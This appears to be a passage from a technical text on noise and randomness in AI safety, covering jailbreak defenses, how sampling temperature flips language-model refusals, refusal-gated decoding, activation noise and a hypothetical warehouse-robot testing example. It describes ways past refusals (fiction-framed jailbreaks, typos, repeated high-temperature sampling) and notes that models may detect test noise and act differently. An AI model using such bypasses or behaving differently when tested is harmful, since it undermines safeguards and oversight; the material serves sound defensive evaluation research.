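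Many jailbreaks contain no odd string. They present a harmful request as fiction, give the model a character to play, or spread the request over several innocent-looking messages. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested six defenses against 100 such prompts from public sources, using six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. SmoothLLM's certificate doesn't apply to these prompts, because their harmful meaning runs through the whole text and survives a few typing errors. The perplexity filter also failed, flagging none of 3,000 records, because fluent text looks probable.

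Altering characters even made some of these attacks more successful than they were without the defense. The spelling errors may have kept the model's safety training from triggering a refusal while leaving the request clear enough to answer. Pratap and colleagues also found that, for a given kind of attack, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of defense. Their attackers didn't adapt to the defenses, so one who did might succeed more often.

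Replacing words instead of characters keeps the text readable. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, hide random words, fill the gaps with synonyms, discard copies whose meaning has drifted, and take a vote. If a prompt has 20 words and each copy keeps four of them, a word changed by an attacker appears in 20% of copies. In the worst case this moves 20 percentage points of the vote from one answer to the other, so the winner needs a lead of more than 40 points. The lead must exceed 74 points for two changed words, and no lead is large enough for three. The certificate can cover more changes under the assumption that synonyms absorb part of their effect, but rewriting a request as fiction changes far more than a few words.

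*CluCERT* has another gap. Before adding noise, it asks a language model to pick the most important words, and the certificate counts changes to those words only. Changing one word in the original prompt might alter which words the model picks, and the proof doesn't cover that.

### How sampling temperature affects refusals

Most language models use noise when they generate text, even when no defense has been added. At each step, the model gives a score z to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The program then draws a token with probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the sampling temperature.

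Suppose a model receives a harmful request and, at temperature T = 1, starts a refusal with probability 99% and a helpful answer with probability 1%. At T = 0.5, the chance that it starts the helpful answer falls to 0.01%. At T = 2, it rises to 9%. At T = 0, the program always picks the highest-scoring word (greedy decoding), so it always starts the refusal.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) put 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, five times at each of four temperatures. A language model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table shows the flip rate, the share of requests whose five answers at a given temperature didn't all get the same label.

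| Temperature | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 | Gemma 3 | Qwen 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 9.2% | 4.9% | 12.0% | 7.8% |
| 0.3 | 12.7% | 15.4% | 9.9% | 17.6% | 13.9% |
| 0.7 | 17.2% | 20.1% | 11.3% | 18.6% | 16.8% |
| 1.0 | 23.6% | 22.8% | 12.6% | 18.4% | 19.4% |

Answers can differ even at T = 0, when the program makes no random draws. Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order from one run to the next, and the resulting rounding differences can change which word the model picks when two are nearly tied. Llama gave five identical answers to 73.4% of requests at T = 0, and Qwen 2.5 did so for only 17.6%. The judge also sometimes labeled identical texts differently, which caused at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at T = 0.

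A flip doesn't always involve a harmful answer. Across all 20 answers to each request, an average of 24.9% of requests flipped, but only 11.4% did if partial compliance counts as refusal. Answers were unstable for 89% of copyright requests, compared with 22% of hacking requests and none of the 15 self-harm requests.

The average compliance rate was lowest at T = 1.0, at 3.0%. Larsen warns that the answers may have been less coherent, so that fewer of them dealt with the request at all. In that case the rate would have fallen because the models lost ability, not because randomness made them safer, and a fair comparison would also have to check how well they answer harmless questions at each temperature.

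A low average also gives little protection against an attacker who asks repeatedly. For 454 of the 3,504 combinations of request and model, at least one of the 20 answers complied. For those combinations, an attacker would need a median of two tries. Most are borderline cases in which the model complies about as often as it refuses. With greedy decoding, the model would give the same answer every time in many of these cases, and in some it would always comply.

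### Taking the randomness out of the refusal

Users often want a high temperature because it makes stories and ideas more varied, but ordinary sampling produces nonsense at very high temperatures. Newer methods exclude improbable words before each draw, which makes higher temperatures usable. They also make the answer more coherent when the model fails to refuse a harmful request.

Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, tested seven models on 2,650 harmful and harmless prompts. They recorded which prompts each model refused under greedy decoding, then sampled ten answers to each refused prompt at higher temperatures. At T = 2.0, an average of 91.9% of the refused prompts were refused again in a single sample.

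Their method generates refusals greedily and samples all other answers. The program starts writing greedily and, after each word, checks the text against a list of known refusal openings. If the text stops matching, usually within a few words, the program discards it and samples an answer at the chosen temperature. Otherwise, it finishes the refusal greedily and returns it. The method preserved 98.3% of refusals at T = 2.0 and increased the typical waiting time by 2.2% to 4.3% for prompts that the model didn't refuse.

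The difference is larger when someone samples many times. The table for four of the seven models shows the share of refused prompts that got at least one coherent answer other than a refusal in ten samples.

| Model | Ordinary sampling, T = 1.0 | Ordinary sampling, T = 2.0 | Refusal-gated, T = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 6.8% | 14.5% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2% | 15.6% | 2.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 17.2% | 25.1% | 11.9% |
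| Gemma 4 E4B | 16.9% | 38.2% | 5.9% |

Across the seven models at T = 2.0, the share ranged from 14.5% to 38.2% with ordinary sampling and from 1.5% to 11.9% with the new method. If every refusal had the same 8.1% chance of failing on each sample, 57% would fail at least once in ten samples. The observed shares are lower, which suggests that the failures are concentrated in certain prompts, as in Anthropic's prompt-injection tests. Part of the gap may also arise because some of the 8.1% were nonsense, which the table leaves out.

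Howard and colleagues did not count nonsense as a surviving refusal or a coherent answer, which avoids the ambiguity in Larsen's compliance rate. This mattered because 99.97% of Llama's answers at T = 2.0 were degenerate with its usual sampling settings. The researchers had to use a different sampling method for that model.

The start of an answer largely decides whether the model refuses. In one test, 87 of Qwen 2.5's 91 greedy refusals of harmful requests began with the same few words of apology. At T = 2.0, 43% of samples departed from the greedy opening within four tokens, and about half of those no longer matched any known refusal. One unlucky token near the start can therefore change the whole answer. The influence of the opening also explains why the method needs only a short greedy start to spot most refusals. It works less well for Qwen 2.5, where the program missed about a fifth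 of the refusals.

The gain comes entirely from removing noise. Greedy decoding for the whole answer would protect the refusals at least as well, and the method is useful only because users want varied answers to other requests. The method can't correct the model's mistakes about which requests to refuse. If the model complies with a harmful request under greedy decoding, the method samples an answer as usual. It also preserves mistaken refusals, such as declining to give the medical records of Sherlock Holmes.

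### Noise inside the network

Researchers inject noise into activations by adding a random Gaussian value to each number a layer outputs before the next layer uses it. Some instead switch off random entries, as dropout does in training. In *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, Shahani and colleagues (2025) added Gaussian noise to the activations of several open models. Harmful answers became more common, but the models' step-by-step reasoning held up, so general damage to the models can't easily explain the loss of refusals.

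Part of the explanation may be statistical. Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests, and noise reverses 10% of its refusals and 10% of its harmful answers. The share of harmful answers rises from 5% to 14%, because the model started with far more refusals than harmful answers. If it had instead complied with 95% of the requests, the same noise would have reduced the share of harmful answers from 95% to 86%. Noise also had effects in both directions on the robots at the edge of the staircase. *Can Typos Cause Harm?* reports changes in both directions after small edits to harmful prompts that preserved their meaning, with some unsafe answers becoming refusals.

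The effect also depends on the strength of the noise. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) studied looped models, which pass a text through the same layers several times before answering. At a moderate noise level, some models skipped their usual reasoning and refused in one line, which raised their refusal rate. At four times that level, one type of looped model stopped refusing, but its answers were broken or off-topic rather than harmful. Counting only refusals would make the first case look safer and the second more dangerous, but in both cases the models had lost some ability.

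Averaging can make internal noise more useful. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (Hase, Rashid and colleagues, 2024) adds noise to the vectors that represent the words of the prompt, then combines the results from the noisy versions each time the model chooses a word. This resembles randomized smoothing. Shahani's experiments did not average out the noise, so the two results are compatible. A fair test of averaging would compare it with the same model run once without noise.

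Researchers also add noise inside a model to test how robust its safety training is. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) disturbed the activations for particular sentences and found that models could recognize the disturbance when asked two-choice questions. This complicates such tests, because a model that can tell when it is being tested this way might behave differently than it would under accidental noise.

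### Models caught in repetition loops

Low temperatures protect refusals, but they can make a model loop, repeating the same passage until it reaches its length limit. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) tested several open reasoning models on problems from a high-school mathematics contest. All of them looped at low temperatures. Within a model family, smaller models looped more, and harder problems caused more looping in most models.

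Suppose that at the end of a passage a model has a 95% chance of repeating it and a 5% chance of moving on. Greedy decoding repeats it forever. Sampling at T = 1 moves on after 20 passes on average, and at T = 2 after about five. But each repetition makes another more likely, so escape becomes harder over time. If the chance of repeating rises to 99.9%, sampling at T = 1 takes about 1,000 more passes on average.

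Raising the temperature adds randomness that lets a model escape a loop, but it doesn't correct the preference that trapped it. The clearest evidence comes from distilled models, which learn by imitating the answers of a larger "teacher". At the same low temperatures, they looped far more than their teachers. If greedy decoding alone caused the loops, the teachers should have looped about as much. The distilled models seem to have learned their teachers' reasoning imperfectly, and they make similar small errors at successive steps. Greedy decoding then amplifies these errors into a loop. Better training would address the underlying errors.

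Memory is a better remedy than randomness here, as it was for the robot in the two identical rooms. The program that runs a language model has a record of the text so far, so it can detect a repeated passage without randomness and steer the model away from it. One common method, the repetition penalty, lowers the score of words that have already appeared. Qwen 2.5's default settings include a mild one. A strong penalty can introduce errors into proofs and programs, which often have to repeat the same symbols.

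Raising the temperature for every answer to prevent loops also makes refusals less reliable. It would be safer to decode greedily and raise the temperature only after the program detects a loop. By then the model has normally either refused or begun to answer, so the added randomness can't change the opening words of a refusal.

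## How can a real benefit of noise be told from an artifact?

This section uses a hypothetical warehouse robot with invented numbers. A learned policy drives the robot between the shelves. Its distance sensor rounds to the nearest half metre, and the robot brakes when the average of its last ten readings falls below 1 metre. The company adds Gaussian noise to the signal before the rounding. It tries 20 noise levels, with 10,000 simulated trips at each, and reports the best result: 18 collisions per 10,000 trips, compared with 60 without noise.

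The claim is plausible because noise added before rounding acts as dither and the robot averages its readings. But a weak baseline, a slower robot or a lucky choice of noise level could also explain the drop. Testers therefore run several versions of the robot, each on 100,000 fresh trips.

| Version of the invented robot | Collisions per 10,000 trips | Trips per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no noise | 60 | 30 |
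| With noise | 24 | 27 |
| No noise, retuned braking distance | 36 | 28 |
| No noise, constant offset equal to the noise's mean | 50 | 29 |
| Offsets that repeat in a fixed order | 25 | 27 |
| No noise, retuned and slowed down | 30 | 27 |

### Choosing the noise level on separate data

On new trips, the noisy robot has 24 collisions per 10,000 trips instead of the reported 18. The company picked the noise level with the fewest collisions, and that count was probably low partly because the noise helped and partly by chance. If noise had no effect and the true rate were 30 at every level, chance alone would give the counts a standard deviation of about 5.5. The lowest of 20 counts would then be around 20, and the noise would seem to prevent a third of the collisions.

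The remedy is to choose the noise level on one set of trips and count collisions at that level on another. If the gain disappears on the second set, it came from the selection. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) recommends using different environments for tuning and for comparison, which here would mean different warehouse layouts.

In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such selection by tuning prompts for eleven language models on mathematics and law questions. Scoring the best prompt on the questions used to select it gave results 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points higher, on average, than selecting on half of the questions and scoring on the other half. This difference can reverse the result of a close comparison. With one tuning method, the best mathematics prompt for the model GLM-4 scored 25.7%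 on the questions used to select it, just above the default prompt's 25.5%, but about 24.8% on held-out questions.

In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), a search program selected three reward functions using three training runs per task, and all three scored lower on ten fresh runs. But three reward functions picked by a simple random search scored higher on fresh runs, so selection may not be the only reason the scores changed.

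### Retuning the noise-free robot

The company tried 20 noise levels but only one braking distance for the robot without noise. When the testers try 20 braking distances, again on separate trips, the noise-free robot's collisions fall from 60 to 36. Retuning alone therefore achieves two-thirds of the improvement seen with noise. If it had reduced collisions to 24 at the same working speed, the comparison would have shown no benefit from noise.

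Such large effects from tuning are common. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for training simulated robots to earn reward while limiting damage. In a task where a robot pushes a block past hazards, changing one training setting raised the reward of three methods from 25–34 to about 81, above the previous leader. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), in 92% of cases the choice of settings changed results more than repeating the training did. Among the best quarter of settings, the two kinds of variation were about equal.

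The noisy agent and the noise-free baseline should be tuned over a similar number of settings. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, note that picking the best setting inflates its score more when there are more settings to choose from and fewer runs of each. A noisy agent has at least one extra setting, so fresh test data matter even when both agents are carefully tuned.

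### Replacing the noise by its mean

The amplifier that adds the noise is slightly off centre and shortens the readings by 0.1 metres on average, so the robot brakes earlier. Testers can switch off the random part and subtract 0.1 metres from every reading. That change alone lowers the count from 60 to 50. If it had lowered the count to 24, the randomness would have contributed nothing. The noise test on dimmed digits lacked this control.

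The constant has to equal the mean of the noise that reaches the sensor after any clipping. A good retuning usually covers the same shift, but this test needs only one new version of the robot and helps show where a gain came from.

### Fixing the random draws

The testers next replace the random values with ten evenly spaced offsets that repeat in the same order. The robot now has 25 collisions per 10,000 trips, compared with 24 with random values, a difference that chance could easily explain. The improvement therefore requires offsets that vary from one reading to the next, but they don't have to be unpredictable. Strictly speaking, the noise has no real benefit here, because a deterministic robot does as well. Varying the offsets may still have a real benefit, but both versions have to pass the remaining comparisons.

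Testers should fix a whole sequence of random draws, or for a vote the whole set of noisy copies. Freezing a single value for all readings would create a constant offset and leave nothing to average, so even a benefit that comes from averaging would vanish. Lucas and colleagues, who fixed the draws of three image defenses, recommend that anyone who publishes a randomized defense also test a deterministic version of it.

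If a benefit comes from unpredictability, it should disappear when the random draws are fixed in advance and given to the attacker. The attacker must know the draws because a guard who follows a secret, randomly drawn schedule is as hard to predict as one who flips a coin every night.

### Matching ability and activity

The noisy robot makes 27 trips an hour, and the retuned noise-free robot makes 28. To compare them fairly, the testers lower the noise-free robot's top speed until it also makes 27. Its collisions fall from 36 to 30 per 10,000 trips. The noisy robot has 24, so the noise's remaining advantage is 6 collisions per 10,000 trips. If the slowed noise-free robot had also had 24, the noise would have helped only by slowing the robot down.

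Testers can also run the noise-free robot at several speeds and plot collisions against trips per hour. If the noisy robot's point lies on that curve, changing the speed gives the same result without noise. The plot would also reveal an agent that is safe only because it does nothing, like the standing hopper.

A safety score alone can hide such differences. In the tests by Tomilin and colleagues, only one method stayed within its damage limit on every task at the two harder levels, but it never had the highest reward among the safe methods at those levels. *ROBOGATE* (2026), a test for robots that grasp objects, requires several criteria to be met together, including no collisions, at least 92% successful grasps and an average duration of at most 1.1 times a baseline. For language models, the comparison has to count refusals separately from the incoherent answers that high temperatures produce.

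### Attackers, repeated attempts and longer episodes

If the company also claims that the noise makes its robots harder to fool, it has to test them against someone trying to fool them. Suppose a prankster puts reflective tape on pillars to make them look farther away, and tunes the tape on a noise-free robot. That robot crashes on every pass at 80% of the pillars and never at the others. The noisy robot crashes on 35% of passes at each pillar, so it looks much safer. But when the prankster tunes new tape to the noisy robot's average reading, that robot crashes on 79% of passes, which would count against the noise as a defense.

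Repeated attempts can undo the apparent protection even without new tape. If passes are independent, the noisy robot crashes at least once in four passes 82% of the time, compared with 80% for the noise-free robot. The test should therefore allow as many attempts as an attacker would have in practice.

Random agents also need more tests per situation than deterministic ones. Larsen compared the verdict from one answer per prompt with the verdict from many. For Llama 3.1 8B, the two agreed 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.0.

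Testers should also run longer episodes. A robot that makes 27 trips an hour makes 216 in an eight-hour shift. If trips are independent, the noisy robot should have at least one collision on 40% of shifts and the slowed noise-free robot on 48%. In 1,000 simulated shifts, the noisy robot has at least one collision on 41%, close to the prediction. A much higher share would be evidence against the noise. For example, noisy readings might gradually corrupt the robot's map, which short trips would hide because each one starts with a fresh map.

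### Which comparisons fit which explanation

A claim about ordinary accidents doesn't need a test against an adaptive attacker, but almost every claim needs comparisons that account for retuning and match the agents' ability. The table lists the strongest challenge to each explanation and the expected effect of fixing the random draws.

| How the noise is said to help | Strongest noise-free or adversarial challenge | If the draws are fixed |
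|---|---|---|
| It lifts a weak signal over a threshold | Move the threshold, or add the noise's mean | Benefit remains if the values still vary between readings |
| It lets errors average out | Finer rounding, or evenly spaced offsets | Benefit remains with enough different values |
| It teaches caution or recovery in training | Penalties for risk, or examples of recovery | No effect if the finished agent runs without noise |
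| It keeps an opponent guessing | An adaptive attacker with repeated attempts | Benefit disappears once the opponent knows the draws |
| It breaks ties or repetition | Memory, or different serial numbers | Benefit remains if the choices still differ where they must |

### How many training runs are enough?

The result of training depends on random numbers, such as the network's starting weights. Researchers call one training run a seed, after the number that starts the random-number generator. If the company tested the noise on only one trained policy, 100,000 trips would measure that policy well but reveal little about a policy trained from another seed.

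Patterson and colleagues measured how often small studies rank learning methods wrongly. They trained four methods 250 times on six simple tasks at every setting, then drew small samples of these runs to simulate 10,000 studies. With three runs per setting, between 7% and 54% of the simulated studies got the ranking wrong, depending on the task, and cliff walking was the worst. With 30 runs the error rate was still 22% on one task, and with 100 runs it was at most 1%.

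Some developers had their agents explore with noise that drifts smoothly from one step to the next, while others used independent Gaussian noise, and nobody had carefully compared the two. Patterson and colleagues tried 36 settings with three runs on each of 28 simulated control tasks, then ran the best setting 30 more times per task. They found no meaningful difference between the two kinds of noise.

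Results from small samples can also look more certain than they are. In the experiments by Tomilin and colleagues, the 95% margin of error was about 90% of the average score with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. On two tasks, the margin was smaller with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to have similar scores.

For a difference Δ between two versions, when results vary between seeds with standard deviation σ, the usual formula calls for about

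n = 16·(σ/Δ)² seeds per version

to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, *What Broke & Why* (2026) calculates that a 5-point gain needs 16 seeds, a 3-point gain 44 and a 2-point gain about 99.

Pairing can reduce these numbers. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) starts each version from the same 50 random states and averages the 50 differences. The warehouse testers train ten policies and run each with and without noise on the same 10,000 trips. The slowed noise-free version has 6 more collisions per 10,000 trips on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 8. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 11.7, so the noise's advantage is probably real but could be tiny. With three policies and the same average and spread, the interval would run from −14 to 26.

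The company should also name its main measure of harm before the test. If it checked 20 unrelated measures, from scrapes to hard braking, and noise affected none of them, it would still have a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" effect at the 5% level. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends correcting for this. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of measures.

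### Failures too rare to appear in the test

Most of the invented robot's collisions are scrapes against shelves. The company cares far more about hitting a person, which neither version did in the 100,000 trips. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with warning in 1983 that seeing no events doesn't mean there is no risk.

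If a failure has probability p on each run, n independent runs all go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 100 clean episodes, the bound is about 3%. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives 13.9% for 20 clean trials and 5.8% for 50. According to *R-BED* (2026), getting below 1% takes 299 clean trials, and getting below 0.1% takes 2,995. For the warehouse, 100,000 clean trips leave a bound of 3 in 100,000. A fleet of 50 robots makes 10,800 trips per shift, so if the true rate were at that bound, the fleet would hit someone about every three shifts.

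The rule assumes independent trials, but *Physical AI* points out that robot trials often share a setup or an operator. Repeating the same start is especially misleading for a deterministic robot in an unchanging simulator, because a hundred repeats give no more information than one. Testers need to vary the situations as well as the random draws.

Showing that noise reduces a rare risk is harder still. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a test of 520 prompts on which a language model does nothing harmful. This result is 77% as likely if the true harm rate is 0.1% as if it is 0.05%, so it hardly favours either rate. But it is only 7% as likely at a rate of 1% as at 0.5%, which makes it strong evidence for 0.5% over 1%.

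Waiting for rare failures soon becomes impractical. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) describes a robot that failed 3.6 times in 10,000 runs, so its developers would need about 280,000 runs to see 100 failures. The alternative is importance sampling, in which testers create dangerous situations more often than they occur in use and give each resulting failure a smaller weight. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) also includes some ordinary situations in the sample, which prevents any single failure from getting a very large weight.

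The method can go wrong if testers overlook a kind of danger. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) gives an example with three separate failure regions, where an existing method missed one and its estimate was biased as a result. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes a similar risk in language models. Noise may also change which situations are dangerous, so testers should search for failures separately with the noise on and off.

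In the warehouse, a person steps in front of a robot about once in 5,000 trips. The testers stage this with a dummy 5,000 times for each version. The noisy robot hits the dummy 30 times and the slowed noise-free robot 10 times, probably because noise sometimes makes the dummy look farther away when there is no time left to average the readings. At these rates, the noisy robot would hit 1.2 people per million ordinary trips and the slowed robot 0.4. Both rates are far too low to show up reliably in 100,000 trips.

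Per million trips, the noise prevents about 600 scrapes but adds 0.8 injuries. If a scrape costs €50 and an injury €500,000, the noise saves €30,000 in scrapes and adds €400,000 in injuries. The company could switch the noise off whenever people are in the aisle, but that new version of the robot would need its own tests.
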